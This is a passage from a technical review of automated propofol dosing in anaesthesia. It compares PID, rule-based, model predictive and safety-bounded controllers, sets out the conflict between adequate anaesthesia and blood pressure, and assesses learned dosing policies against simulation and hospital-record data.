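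The team then chose the faster gains given above, which reduced the smallest gain margin to 1.9 and the smallest delay margin to 87 seconds. Some of the BIS delays in the previous section were longer than 87 seconds. These gains might therefore be unsafe with a BIS monitor, even though they worked with the NeuroSENSE, whose delay is known and constant.

The standard test for adults is a set of 44 virtual patients that Bibian and colleagues published in 2006. They fitted these models to recordings of real inductions in patients aged 18 to 60. The recordings cover only the first minutes, so the models poorly predict how strongly a patient responds to an infusion that has run for hours.

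All adults have the same gains except K, which is proportional to lean body mass. The software estimates lean mass from sex, weight and height. *An Explicit Reference Governor Scheme for Closed-Loop Anesthesia* (Hosseinzadeh, van Heusden and colleagues, 2019) gives a man's lean mass in kilograms as 0.328 times his weight plus 0.339 times his height in centimetres, minus 29.5. For two men 175 cm tall who weigh 80 kg and 120 kg, the estimated lean masses are 56 kg and 69 kg. The heavier man therefore receives 23% more propofol for the same error, although he weighs 50% more.

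A stable controller can still overshoot. In the same paper's simulations, 26 of the 44 virtual patients were in danger of an overdose, which the paper associates with an index below 40, when the PID controller ran without any further limits. A safety layer prevented this but doubled the average induction time, from 3.1 to 6.2 minutes. (The next section explains how such layers work.)

### Would a cleverer controller do better?

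In *Robust PID control of propofol anaesthesia*, Gonzalez-Cava, Bagge Carlson and colleagues (2021) used 47 virtual children to look for the limits of the PID design. They first tuned one PID controller for the whole set, then a separate one for each child. Finally, they gave each child its own controller with about 400 adjustable parameters, to approach the best that any linear controller could do. All the designs had to meet the same robustness requirements.

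The individual PID controllers performed almost as well as the complex ones, and both clearly outperformed the shared PID controller. Most of the shared controller's shortfall therefore comes from having to suit every patient at once. Van Heusden, Ansermino and Dumont reached a similar conclusion in *Performance of robust PID and Q-design controllers for propofol anesthesia*. Their more complex controller reduced the overshoot, but several virtual children took more than five minutes to lose consciousness.

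Tuning a controller to an individual patient is difficult because nobody knows the patient's model beforehand. Soltesz and colleagues proposed using the same cautious controller for every patient during induction, then retuning it once based on how the patient responded. In simulation, this improved the response to surgery by 20 to 30%. However, Wahlquist, van Heusden and colleagues (2020) argue in *Individualized closed-loop anesthesia through patient model partitioning* that an induction usually provides too little information to identify a full model.

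Wahlquist and colleagues tried a simpler approach, dividing the 47 virtual children into a younger and an older group, each with its own gains. This reduced the worst child's error after a simulated surgical disturbance (measured as squared error over time) by 29%, nearly as much as the 32% reduction with 47 individual controllers. The typical child benefited much less, with a 5% reduction compared with 19% for individual controllers.

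Better scaling of the dose can also make patients' responses more alike. Van Heusden, Soltesz and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing robust PID control of propofol anesthesia for children*, replaced body weight in the dose calculation with a formula that counts a 28 kg child as 35 kg, because young children need more propofol per kilogram. This shortened induction in children aged 5 to 10 while still meeting the robustness limit.

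### Rules instead of gains

Other systems follow rules. CONCERT-CL, for example, steps the target of a TCI pump up or down according to the BIS. CLADS, developed in India, changes the infusion rate directly. According to *Robotic Anesthesia*, its rules use the distance from a BIS of 50, the time since the infusion began, and the delays in the monitor and in the drug's effect. *Technical and clinical evaluation of a closed loop TIVA system* describes a controller based on fuzzy logic, which turns an expert's verbal rules into smooth curves so that the dose doesn't change abruptly.

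Changing a TCI target in steps has the practical advantage that the pump tapers the infusion by itself, even when the signal is lost. A PID controller that sets the infusion rate directly reduces it only after the index has fallen below its target, and it needs a separate fallback mode for a lost signal.

Rules are harder to analyse, though. Designers can calculate gain and delay margins for a PID controller and a set of virtual patients, but there is no comparable figure for a set of steps, averages and waiting times. For rules, they mostly have to simulate many cases.

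Clinicians have also criticised PID control. *Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs* warns that a PID controller may oscillate, reacts late to sudden changes and can become erratic when the signal is lost. Robust tuning largely resolves the oscillation, and a fallback mode helps when the signal fails. Any system that works only by feedback will still react late.

### Bounds on the predicted concentration

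Robust tuning assumes that the monitor works and that the patient resembles someone in the model set. The Vancouver group added safety bounds in case either assumption fails. In a 2014 conference paper, van Heusden and colleagues set these bounds at 1.5 and 8 mg/l of propofol at the effect site, as predicted by the Schnider model. At each step, the software calculates the highest and lowest infusion rates that keep the prediction between these values. This calculation does not use the index, so it continues when the monitor fails.

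The bounds come from published data on propofol with and without remifentanil:

| Situation | Effect-site propofol (mg/l) |
|---|---|
| With remifentanil, patients wake after the infusion stops | about 1.6 |
| With remifentanil, 95% of patients do not respond | about 2.7 |
| Without an opioid, half of patients lose consciousness | 3.4 |
| Without an opioid, patients stop responding to stimulation | 10 to 15 |

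The lower bound is thus slightly below the concentration at which patients typically wake, even with an opioid. It prevents the controller from withdrawing propofol completely, but it does not guarantee unconsciousness. The researchers chose the upper bound to protect blood pressure. It is more than high enough if the patient is receiving remifentanil, but would be too low for many operations without an opioid. If the remifentanil pump failed unnoticed, the upper bound could keep the controller from giving enough propofol to compensate.

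Van Heusden and colleagues took their examples from 45 adults having planned surgery. The patients' median age was 63, so more than half were older than anyone in the 44-patient model set. The controller ran in 42 of the operations, and staff used TCI for part or all of the other three.

The first example is the typical operation from the previous section, in which electrocautery cut off the signal and the syringe later ran empty. Induction took 2 minutes and 35 seconds, and the predicted propofol concentration never reached a safety bound.

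The second patient's index began to fall, then rose, and rose slightly more when staff inserted the airway. The controller kept adding propofol, and by the end of induction, which took just over five minutes, the predicted concentration had reached 8 mg/l. Much of this dose was a response to stimulation that would end before the drug wore off. The upper bound limited the overdose.

The third patient is the slow-clearance patient from the previous section, whose index stayed below 40. This patient needed little propofol to lose consciousness, but the index rose in response to intubation, and the controller increased the dose too far. It then reduced the predicted concentration to the lower bound of 1.5 mg/l, but the true concentration was probably higher. The team lowered the bound to 1 mg/l, and the controller still increased the infusion correctly when the index later rose in response to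 surgery.

### What happens when the controller reaches a bound

A safety bound limits the infusion just as an empty syringe or a stopped pump does, so it can also cause windup. The researchers compared back-calculation with two other remedies in simulation. One, called sliding mode, comes from research on the artificial pancreas and temporarily shifts the target to stop the controller pushing against the bound. The other uses a model of the patient to steer the index back towards the course it would have taken without the bound.

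| Simulated patient | Bound reached | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary induction | Upper | All three methods kept within the bounds; the model-based one overshot most |
| Stimulation five minutes into induction | Upper | Back-calculation overshot least |
| Slow clearance, then surgery at 90 minutes | Lower | Back-calculation responded best to surgery, sliding mode adequately, and the model-based method too weakly |

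The model-based method performed worst of the three, although it is the only one with a mathematical guarantee of stability. It is designed to return to the course that would have occurred without the bound, which is unsuitable here because that course is the overdose or underdose the bound is meant to prevent. It also needs an accurate model, and patients who reach a bound are often those the average model describes poorly.

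Back-calculation is the oldest and simplest of the methods, and these results favour it. But the simulations used only one virtual patient for each situation, with one fault at a time and no measurement noise. The researchers say they left out the most difficult situations.

### The dilemma of the lower bound

A low index at a predicted concentration of 1.5 mg/l has two possible explanations. The monitor may be reading too low, as it can when a paralysed patient is awake, and the bound then prevents the controller from reducing the propofol further. Or the reading may be correct, and the patient may be unusually sensitive to propofol or clear it slowly. The bound then forces the controller to keep giving propofol to a patient who already has too much.

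The illustrative patients from the first section show how limited the protection is. At a true concentration of 1.5 mg/l, the average patient has an index of 80 and may well be awake. An opioid would help, but the margin is small. If the sensitive patient clears propofol so slowly that the true concentration is 3 mg/l when the model predicts 1.5, that patient's index is 31, and the bound stops the controller from correcting it.

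Raising the bound to 2.7 mg/l would protect most patients on remifentanil against a false reading, but it would also overdose many more patients, especially older ones. In the volunteer study described earlier, half of the 75-year-olds lost consciousness at 1.25 mg/l.

Patients can be overdosed when the controller is held at its lower safety bound. *Closed-loop control of Propofol Anesthesia in Adults* (van Heusden, West and colleagues) reports on 51 adults who were under closed-loop control for their whole operation. Four of them accounted for a third of the total time patients spent more than 10 points below the target. In those four, the lower bound, set at 1 or 1.5 mg/l, kept the controller from reducing the dose further.

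According to the 2014 paper, only unusual patients would reach the bounds, and the anaesthetist would then decide what to do. However, West, van Heusden and colleagues (2018), in *Design and Evaluation of a Closed-Loop Anesthesia System With Robust Control*, found that the lower bound became active in 30 of 52 operations when staff set the remifentanil target, and in 51 of 75 when a controller also adjusted the remifentanil. Some of these episodes may have been short and harmless, such as those in the minutes after an overshoot at induction. But if most patients reach the bound, an alert that it is active is of little use for identifying which patient needs attention.

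Soltesz sees hard limits mainly as a way to keep the system in a state from which a human can easily recover by taking over. This works if the anaesthetist can tell whether the patient really is too deep or the index is wrong. Burst suppression on the raw EEG would suggest that the patient really is too deep. A recent large dose of muscle relaxant gives more reason to doubt the index.

A gradual shift between monitor and model could also replace a fixed bound. Wahlquist describes a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining an uncertain measurement with a prediction, that gives more weight to the PK/PD model as the monitor's signal quality falls. With a good signal, the controller could then go below 1.5 mg/l for a sensitive patient. But a paralysed patient's signal is often very clean, so the filter would rely on the monitor when it could be reading dangerously low. A fixed lower bound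 still limits the harm then because it doesn't depend on the signal.

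## Can a controller guarantee both enough anaesthesia and enough blood pressure?

No method yet guarantees both for every patient. The safety bounds in the previous section limit the predicted propofol concentration, but a patient's blood pressure can fall dangerously low even when that concentration stays well within them. Engineers have therefore added limits on blood pressure and proved that a controller can keep within all the limits, but the proofs hold only for models of patients. In some of these models, no controller can produce surgical anaesthesia without a large fall in blood pressure.

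### When the two limits conflict

Turned round, the Hill equation converts a limit on an effect into a limit on concentration:

C = EC50 × (E / (1 − E))^(1/g)

*Benchmark Problem*, a test case for safety verification, converts limits on depth of anaesthesia into limits on propofol concentration, and the same method works for blood pressure. Suppose E is the fall in mean arterial pressure as a fraction of its starting value, and g is 2 for both effects. If a patient's EC50 for pressure is 4.1 mg/l, a 50% limit on the fall allows 4.1 mg/l of propofol, a 40% limit allows 3.3 mg/l and a 30% limit allows 2.7 mg/l. The patient's depth curve gives the lowest depth index possible within each limit.

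| Illustrative patient | EC50 for depth (mg/l) | EC50 for pressure (mg/l) | Lowest index, 30% limit | Lowest index, 40% limit | Lowest index, 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-aged | 3 | 4.1 | 56 | 45 | 35 |
| Older, some opioid | 3 | 2 | 84 | 77 | 69 |
| Older, more opioid | 2 | 2 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

The middle-aged patient can have surgery under any of the three limits. With some opioid, the older patient's index cannot get below 69 even if blood pressure is allowed to halve, and a better controller would not change that. More opioid brings the index down to 60 under the 40% limit, although the example leaves out the opioid's own effect on blood pressure.

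These figures describe a steady state, but concentrations rise and fall quickly during induction, so a badly designed controller can break a limit even in a patient who could have stayed within it. The three methods below are meant to prevent that.

### Planning ahead: model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) takes the limits into account when it plans the dose. Hosseinzadeh, van Heusden and colleagues, in *Safety Enforcement in Closed-Loop Anesthesia*, published in 2020, describe a version that recalculates the infusion every five seconds. It uses a PK/PD model to predict the next 20 minutes, and looks for the plan with the lowest cost among those that keep to every limit:

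cost = sum over the 20 minutes of [q × (target − predicted index)² + r × (change in infusion rate)²]

The weights q and r set the trade-off between reaching the target quickly and keeping the infusion steady. The controller applies only the first infusion rate in the plan, then takes a new measurement five seconds later and plans again. If the measured index differs from the prediction, the controller assumes the difference will last and adds it to the whole forecast.

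Unlike a PID controller, MPC accounts for propofol that is already in the blood but has not yet reached the brain. But if a patient's blood pressure is more sensitive to propofol than the model assumes, a dosing plan that keeps the predicted pressure within the limit may not keep the real pressure within it.

### Slowing the target: the explicit reference governor

The explicit reference governor leaves the PID controller as it is and changes the target that the controller follows. It starts with a working target at the awake end of the scale and moves this towards 50:

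speed of the working target = κ × safety margin × direction

Here κ is a constant and the direction is towards the final target. To calculate the safety margin, the software assumes the working target stays at its current value and predicts the infusion rate, drug concentrations and blood pressure until they have peaked. The margin is the smallest predicted distance to any limit. The working target moves quickly when the margin is large and stays where it is when there is none.

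This safety layer doubled the average induction time in the simulations described earlier, partly because its predictions are based on an average patient. To account for error, the designers subtract a fixed allowance from the limit. They set the allowance at the largest discrepancy they found when simulating 1,000 virtual patients in each of four age groups. For the concentration that determines blood pressure, it is 0.9 mg/l. In patients aged 40 to 59, a 50% fall in pressure corresponds to 4.13 mg/l, so the working target stops moving once the predicted peak reaches about 3.2 mg/l. This lower ceiling applies to every patient in the age group, including those whom the average model describes well.

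### Overriding the dose: safety-preserving control

Safety-preserving control also keeps the PID controller, but overrides its dose when a limit might be broken. It relies on the viability kernel, the set of states from which the limits can still be kept. A state is the drug concentration in every compartment of the model.

A patient can be within the limits and already outside the kernel, because propofol in the blood goes on acting after the pump stops. Suppose the limit is 4 mg/l at the effect site for blood pressure, the concentration there is 3.5 mg/l, and the controller stops the pump. With the Marsh model's rates, a half-time of five minutes for blood pressure, and no allowance for drug flowing back from other tissues, the outcome depends on the blood concentration at that moment:

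- At 6 mg/l in the blood, the effect-site concentration peaks at about 3.8 mg/l, and the limit holds.
- At 8 mg/l in the blood, it peaks at just over 4.1 mg/l, and nothing the controller does can prevent that.

Both patients are within the limit when the pump stops, but only the patient with 6 mg/l is inside the kernel. A controller that waits until the patient is near the limit will act too late to keep the patient within it.

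Engineers can calculate the kernel before the operation. If it turns out to be empty, no dosing scheme can meet all the limits. If it is not, the system mixes two doses:

dose = (1 − β) × PID dose + β × safe dose

When the patient's state is well inside the kernel, β is zero and the PID controller has full control. β rises as the state nears the edge and reaches 1 there. The safe dose is the one that moves the state back inside most directly, which near an upper limit means stopping the pump.

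The override can make the controller less robust. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) describes a similar safety filter for aircraft that kept every simulated flight within its pitch-rate limits. While the filter was active, however, the engineers could no longer guarantee the robustness margins designed into the original controller. Likewise, the gain and delay margins in the previous section apply to the PID controller alone, so they may not hold while the override is changing its propofol dose.

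### Comparing the three on 44 virtual patients

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues tested all three methods on the standard set of 44 virtual adults, with the same limits for each:

- an infusion rate of 0 to 600 ml/h of 1% propofol;
- at most 10 mg/l of propofol in the blood;
- 1.5 to 8 mg/l at the effect site for depth;
- a fall in blood pressure of at most 50%.

They tuned MPC to behave much like the PID controller when no limit was near, so differences in the results should come mostly from how each method enforces the limits.

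In the first scenario, an ordinary induction without disturbances, all three kept every virtual patient within the limits.

| | Reference governor | Safety-preserving control | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average induction time (min) | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Longest induction time (min) | 30.9 | 11.6 | 7.2 |
| Average overshoot (index points below 50) | 14.0 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| Largest overshoot (index points below 50) | 30.3 | 30.9 | 26.7 |
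| Average propofol used for induction (mg) | 192 | 172 | 158 |

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues call the half-hour induction clinically unacceptable. The longest induction times with the other two methods could also delay securing the airway and starting surgery. They suspect that no method could anaesthetise every patient in less than five minutes under these limits.

The upper limits apply only to predicted concentrations, so a sensitive patient can be much too deeply anaesthetised while still well below them. An overshoot of 31 points takes the index down to 19, which is far too deep, yet that patient counts as safe in the simulation. Conversely, with safety-preserving control and MPC, some patients became anaesthetised but their index then rose back above 60 while a limit held back the infusion. In a real operation, that might happen just as the surgeon was about to start.

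The second scenario added surgical stimulation, which drove one patient's predicted concentration towards the 8 mg/l limit. Safety-preserving control reacted most strongly, stopping the pump and letting the concentration fall well below the limit. With MPC, the concentration never reached the limit, and induction still finished faster than with the PID controller alone. The governor was slower than safety-preserving control, partly because the researchers had given it an extra allowance for disturbances.

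In the third scenario, one patient cleared propofol slowly. The index stayed low, so the controllers cut the dose until the predicted concentration reached the lower limit of 1.5 mg/l. When surgery raised the index after 70 minutes, safety-preserving control increased the infusion quickly. MPC responded more weakly, probably because its model did not fit this patient.

The governor, which is meant to prevent overdoses, caused one. At the lower limit, it had moved the working target to a deeper level, which kept the PID controller from cutting the infusion any further. The PID controller then compared the rising index with this deeper target, calculated an error that was much too large, and gave far more propofol than it would have given without the governor.

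Some methods give stronger guarantees than others. The governor's allowance covers even unrealistically large errors in the model of depth, which makes inductions slow. Safety-preserving control comes with a proof that a safe dose exists for every state in the kernel. MPC keeps to the limits if its predictions are right, but its model is least accurate for the patients most likely to reach a limit. A practical advantage of the governor and safety-preserving control is that engineers can add them to a controller that already works.

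All three blood pressure guarantees are weaker than they look. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues assumed that each patient's pressure would follow the average curve for their age from the study by Kazama and colleagues. None of the 44 patients was over 60. For patients aged 70 to 85, Kazama and colleagues' figure of about 2 mg/l leaves hardly any room above the lower limit of 1.5 mg/l.

### Nine patients at risk

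Yousefi and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the patient's pressure response is unknown. They had fitted ten models of how propofol lowers mean arterial pressure, using recordings of ten inductions in patients who needed continuous blood pressure measurement through an arterial line. For nine of these patients they also had a model of anaesthetic depth, so they could simulate both effects together. The patients had received the opioid remifentanil, and the models include its influence.

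The researchers first tested the best case, in which each of nine virtual patients had a guard (a safety-preserving controller) built on that patient's own model, with no measurement noise. They limited the fall in blood pressure to 30%, 40% or 50% and checked the index after 20 minutes. Completing induction meant keeping the index below 60 for more than 30 seconds. All nine patients could do this under the 50% limit, but some could not under the 30% and 40% limits.

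For a patient who starts at a mean arterial pressure of 100 mmHg, these limits are 70, 60 and 50 mmHg. The only limit that worked for everyone, 50 mmHg in this example, is well below the usual threshold of 65 and also below the 55 that Walsh and colleagues linked to organ injury. Nine patients are too few to estimate how common the conflict is. But the guards in this test were given perfect information about each patient, so better information could not have prevented the failures.

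A real system does not have this information. In the next test, the guard was given only that the patient resembled one of the models in the set. A state counted as safe only if the limits could be kept under every model, so the new kernel was the overlap of all the individual kernels. One dosing rule can protect the whole set because more propofol lowers the pressure in every model, though by different amounts. The guard ran the nine pressure models side by side and acted on whichever predicted the largest fall.

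This kept every virtual patient within the 50% limit but prevented most of them from completing induction, because even patients with a robust circulation got only the dose that was safe for the most fragile patient in the set.

To restore induction, Yousefi and colleagues used the measured blood pressure to discard models, a technique known as model falsification. The system removes any model whose prediction differs from the measurement by more than 17 percentage points, then recalculates the kernel from the models that remain. As an invented example, suppose the models predict falls of between 10% and 48% after a few minutes, and the measured fall is 20%. The system removes every model that predicted a fall of more than 37%, and the guard can then allow more propofol.

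With falsification, all nine patients completed induction within the 50% limit and reached an index between 40 and 60. The results were close to those of the guards with perfect knowledge. In two examples from real recordings, the first few minutes of blood pressure data were enough to rule out the outlying models.

Falsification also handles missing data well. If the pressure signal fails, the system has no grounds for discarding a model, so it stays as cautious as before. Other methods estimate a single best model for the patient, and a poor signal can make that estimate wrong.

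### What the proof assumes

The guarantee holds only if one of the models in the set matches the real patient. This was always true in the simulations, because the nine virtual patients were the same nine whose models made up the set. The simulations therefore don't show what would happen to a patient whose blood pressure is more fragile than any of theirs. The guard's worst-case prediction would be too mild for such a patient. The measurements could also contradict every model, leaving the method with none to use. Yousefi and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unrealistic to assume the set includes the patient, and present their work as a proof of concept.

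The guard also needs the drug concentrations. No monitor measures these during surgery, so the guard predicts them with a pharmacokinetic model from the patient's age, weight and other details. The proof assumes this model is exact, but established models such as Marsh and Schnider give widely different predictions.

The 17-point threshold is another weakness. It is the largest difference the researchers found between a patient's measured pressure and the pressure predicted by the model fitted to that patient. The proof treats the whole difference as measurement noise. A line in an artery usually measures pressure quite accurately, so much of the difference probably comes from errors in the model or other influences on the patient. If so, the real fall could exceed the 50% limit even when the predicted fall stays within it.

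Surgery could also cause the system to discard the correct model by raising blood pressure. Garraza-Obaldia and colleagues estimated the rise at the start of a hysteroscopy. For a patient who started at 100 mmHg, it is a change of 28 percentage points, well above the threshold. If the system did discard the correct model, it would allow more propofol, and the patient would be at risk of low blood pressure when the surgical stimulus faded. The models also do not cover bleeding, which would lower the pressure with no change in the dose.

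### What the newest MPC proofs add

Recent theoretical work on MPC focuses on two guarantees. Recursive feasibility means that if the controller can find a plan within the limits now, it will also find one at every later step. Asymptotic stability means that the patient's state settles at the target instead of drifting or oscillating. To prove recursive feasibility, designers require every plan to end in a set of states from which a simple fallback rule would keep the patient within the limits indefinitely. This set is closely related to the viability kernel.

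Raymond, Moussa and colleagues (2025), in *MPC for tracking for anesthesia dynamics*, proved both properties for a controller that doses propofol and remifentanil together. Many earlier controllers fixed the ratio between the two drugs, but this one can use any combination that holds the index at 50, and its designers can set it to favour some combinations over others. The proof assumes noise-free measurements of both drugs' concentrations in every compartment, which no monitor can provide. The only test was a ten-minute simulation of one 56-year-old woman.

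*Incremental Model Predictive Control for Reference Tracking of Nonlinear Anesthesia Dynamics* (Raymond, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem. Its new controller plans changes in the infusion rates instead of the rates themselves, so it does not have to calculate in advance which rate will hold the patient at the target, a calculation that is sensitive to errors in the model. Raymond and colleagues again proved recursive feasibility and asymptotic stability, but only for a patient who matches the model exactly, with a constant target and perfect knowledge of the patient's state.

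They tested the effect of model errors in 1,000 virtual patients aged 18 to 70. A conventional MPC left a lasting error in the average BIS, while the new controller brought the average to the target and reduced the accumulated error by 22%. Under both controllers, the BIS settled in roughly three minutes and the average patient's lowest BIS was about 37, so overshoot below the surgical range was typical. Noise in the BIS also made the infusion rates jump about, which does not match clinical practice.

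Other engineers prefer to add MPC to a controller that clinicians already know. Paolino, Norlund and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting aggressiveness of Depth-of-Hypnosis PID control by MPC-based feedforward*, keep the PID controller and use MPC only when the anesthetist asks for deeper anaesthesia during surgery. A single setting between 1 (PID alone) and 0 (mostly MPC) sets how fast the index moves. In simulations with 13 virtual patients, changing the target from 50 to 40 at the fastest setting took the average patient's index down to 30, the researchers' own safety limit. They explain their caution by noting that there had been few clinical studies of MPC and that mismatch between model and patient had limited its performance.

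None of these three papers includes blood pressure. The only limits on their controllers are the pumps' minimum and maximum rates. Recursive feasibility therefore guarantees that the controller can always find an acceptable pump rate, but a patient's blood pressure could collapse without violating any of the limits. Blood pressure would be easy to add to the equations, but the proofs would then need a pressure model that fits the individual patient. They would face the same uncertainty that stopped Yousefi and colleagues' worst-case guard from anaesthetising most of its patients.

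### Ways out of the conflict

More opioid can ease the conflict, as the third row of the first table shows. But the nine at-risk patients were already receiving remifentanil, and some still could not be anaesthetised without their blood pressure falling by more than 40%. A higher dose might have helped them, but remifentanil also lowers blood pressure. A controller that can choose the ratio of the two drugs, like the one Raymond and colleagues designed in 2025, could search for the combination that anaesthetises a particular patient with the smallest fall in pressure. It would need a model of how both drugs affect blood pressure.

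Yousefi and colleagues note that the infusion rate strongly affects how far blood pressure falls during induction. A slower infusion lowers the peak propofol concentration, but not the concentration the patient needs for the rest of the operation. In their simulations, some patients were still not anaesthetised after 20 minutes even though the guard had already slowed the infusion, so speed was probably not the main obstacle for those patients.

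The opposite approach, a short, high peak of propofol, might make the patient unconscious before blood pressure has fallen far, because depth of anaesthesia responds faster than pressure. The pressure would still fall afterwards unless surgery or another drug raised it in time.

The controller could allow a lower blood pressure or aim for lighter anaesthesia. The 50% limit worked for all nine patients, and the lowest pressures after induction may last only until surgery begins. However, whether a few minutes at 50 mmHg are safe for a frail patient is a medical question that no controller can settle, and the trials of blood pressure targets provide little evidence about pressures that low. A target index of 60 instead of 50 would also reduce the propofol needed, but would increase the risk of awareness.

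Anaesthetists already use vasopressors to raise blood pressure while the patient gets the propofol that surgery requires. Closed-loop systems can also give vasopressors, and in randomised trials they have reduced the time patients spent in hypotension. Buré, Joachim and Di Meglio (2026), in *A risk-aware individualized blood pressure target to avoid hypotension in surgery*, propose a way to fit the dose of the vasopressor norepinephrine to the individual patient.

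Their software records the pressure for ten minutes while the patient receives norepinephrine, and fits a model with seven parameters to the recording. It then calculates the probability that at least one reading will fall below 65 mmHg over the next several minutes. It chooses the lowest pressure target that keeps this probability at or below 5%, and the matching dose. If no dose within the allowed range meets this limit, it makes no recommendation and leaves the decision to the clinician. The margin above 65 mmHg thus depends on how precisely the model predicts the individual patient's pressure, whereas Yousefi and colleagues' worst-case guard had to be the same for every patient.

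In 4,096 virtual patients, the software recommended a dose for 74%. Among those, 6.9% had a blood pressure reading below 65 mmHg, compared with the 5% that the method was meant to guarantee. Sensor noise caused most of these low readings, and the true pressure fell below 65 mmHg in only about one patient in a thousand. With a fixed target of 70 mmHg for everyone, 25% had a low reading.

The forecasts were also overconfident on real data. In the records of 31 surgical patients, the lowest pressure should have fallen below a predicted level 5% of the time, but it did so in 13 of 155 cases (8.4%). Buré and colleagues suspect that the simplified model is partly responsible. More data reduces the uncertainty in its parameter estimates, but it can still predict the wrong response to a new dose.

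This approach would start too late to prevent most hypotension, which occurs within ten minutes of induction, because the software collects data for ten minutes before making its first recommendation. Every virtual patient's blood pressure was below 65 mmHg for part of that time. A system for induction would have to start from population averages or begin the norepinephrine before the propofol.

Adding a vasopressor could cause a pressure guard to allow too much propofol. The guard discards models that predict a larger fall in blood pressure than the monitor measures. If norepinephrine holds the pressure up by more than the 17-point threshold, the guard could discard the correct model, keep only models of patients who tolerate propofol better, and allow a higher dose. The patient would then need more norepinephrine to offset the extra propofol's effect on blood pressure. To avoid this, the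 guard's models would have to include both drugs, and none of these studies has built such a set.

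## Can a learned policy be trusted with the dose?

The evidence so far does not justify trusting a learned policy with the dose. Engineers wrote the dosing rules for the controllers described so far, whereas a learned policy is a dosing rule that software finds by trial and error on virtual patients or by analysing records of past operations. Such policies have outperformed a PID controller in simulation and scored better than anaesthetists in analyses of hospital records. But the scores usually leave out awareness, low blood pressure or both, and very few learned policies have controlled the propofol dose in a real patient.

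### How software learns to dose

Reinforcement learning describes the task in terms of states, actions and rewards. The state is what the system knows at a given moment, such as the depth index, the blood pressure, the patient's age and the recent doses. The action is the next dose. The reward is a number that scores the result, for example +1 for every minute the index spends between 40 and 60. A policy assigns a dose to each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest return:

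return = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With one decision a minute and a γ of 0.99, a reward an hour away counts 55% as much as an immediate one. The policy can therefore learn to hold back propofol now to keep the index from falling too far several minutes later.

To learn a dosing policy, the software needs data on the results of bad doses as well as good ones. Trying bad doses on patients would be unethical, so researchers either simulate patients or use records of what anaesthetists did. Learning from records alone is called offline reinforcement learning.

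The first studies used simulation. In 2011, Moore and colleagues compared a learned controller with a PID controller on a simulated patient. In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (2014), they used a learned controller to give propofol to human volunteers. Its policy was a table that listed one dose for each combination of measurements. The controller kept the BIS closer to its target and steadier than other closed-loop systems had in published studies. But the study had no control group, and the volunteers were not having surgery.

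### Twenty simulated years of practice

A table grows quickly, because every extra measurement multiplies the number of entries. In *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown replaced the table with a small neural network. Every five seconds it receives four numbers:

- the current error in the level of unconsciousness;
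- the change in that level over the past 30 seconds;
- the target;
- the predicted change in effect-site concentration over the next 30 seconds if the pump stopped.

From these, the network computes a probability of infusing propofol. During training, the pump gave 8.35 mg with that probability and otherwise gave nothing. In the main version tested, the probability set the infusion rate directly, so 0.3 meant 30% of the maximum.

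The researchers trained the network in batches. For each batch they created one virtual patient, simulated the same operation 16 times, and kept the 30% of runs with the smallest total error. They then adjusted the network to make the doses in those runs more likely. Each run lasted 10,000 seconds, and training took up to 4,000 batches, or about 20 years of simulated anaesthesia.

They then tested the policy and a PID controller on 1,000 virtual patients.

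| | Learned policy | PID |
|---|---|---|
| Median absolute performance error | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Time more than 5% off target | 6.0% | 12.4% |
| Propofol for induction (mg) | 186 | 210 |
| Propofol for the whole case (mg) | 2,430 | 2,457 |

The policy halved the error with almost the same amount of drug.

### Was it a fair contest?

The PID controller was at a disadvantage because Schamberg and colleagues tuned it on one generic patient, using the 1942 Ziegler–Nichols rule of thumb, but trained the network on patients from the whole range. In the middle of the Hill curve, the most responsive virtual patients reacted 2.25 times as strongly as the generic patient to a change in concentration, and the least responsive reacted 0.4 times as strongly. Robust tuning, described earlier, is designed to handle such differences. The researchers acknowledge that another tuning method might have improved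 the PID controller's results.

The network also received a forecast from a pharmacokinetic model, whereas the PID controller worked from the error alone. Schamberg and colleagues attribute the network's success to this richer input. When they plotted the learned policy against the error and the forecast, the boundary between infusing and not infusing was almost a straight line. An engineer could write a similar rule by hand, so the network's success may owe more to the forecast than to the learning.

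The test patients were drawn from the same unusual ranges as the training patients. The half-time for propofol to reach the brain was 3.3 to 5.4 minutes, longer than either published estimate in the first section. The steepness of the Hill curve ran from 5 to 9, well above the published values. A patient with typical published values would therefore have been unlike any patient the network had trained on. A policy can fail in situations that were rare or absent in its training, a problem called distribution shift.

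Even within the ranges, the policy made larger errors in patients who needed less propofol. Schamberg and colleagues suggest that this partly reflects how they combined the parameters, since a low EC50 also makes the curve steeper. The simulations had no surgical stimulation, no monitor delay and only slight measurement noise. CONCERT-CL's typical error was six times larger, at 10.1%, but it was measured in patients during surgery.

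The reward was the negative of the total distance from the target. The penalty was the same for 30 index points too light as for 30 points too deep, and blood pressure wasn't included. A brief, dangerous error could also reduce the reward less than a long, harmless one. In the two-hour operation from the first section, the index is at 50 except for six minutes at 80, so the total error is 6 × 30 = 180 point-minutes. If the index were at a steady 52 for two hours, the total would be 120 × 2 = 240. The first operation therefore gets the higher reward, even though the patient may have been awake.

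### Learning from 1,293 operations

A policy can be trained on records of past operations without a model of the patient. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning*, started with 6,303 brain operations at West China Hospital. They excluded operations that used inhaled anaesthetics, lasted less than half an hour or had too much missing data, which left 1,293 operations with about 284,000 one-minute records.

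The method, policy constraint Q-learning, estimates a quantity called Q. For a given state and dose, Q is the return the software expects if the patient receives that dose and the policy chooses all the later ones. The estimate starts from the recorded reward and adds the value of the best dose in the next state:

Q(state, dose) ≈ reward + γ × highest Q in the next state

The formula is vulnerable to error because it picks the dose with the highest estimated value. The records can correct a wrong estimate for a dose that anaesthetists often gave, but not for one that nobody gave. If the software overrates such a dose, the formula selects it because of the error and then passes the inflated value back to earlier states. In a simulator, the policy could try the dose, and the result would correct the estimate.

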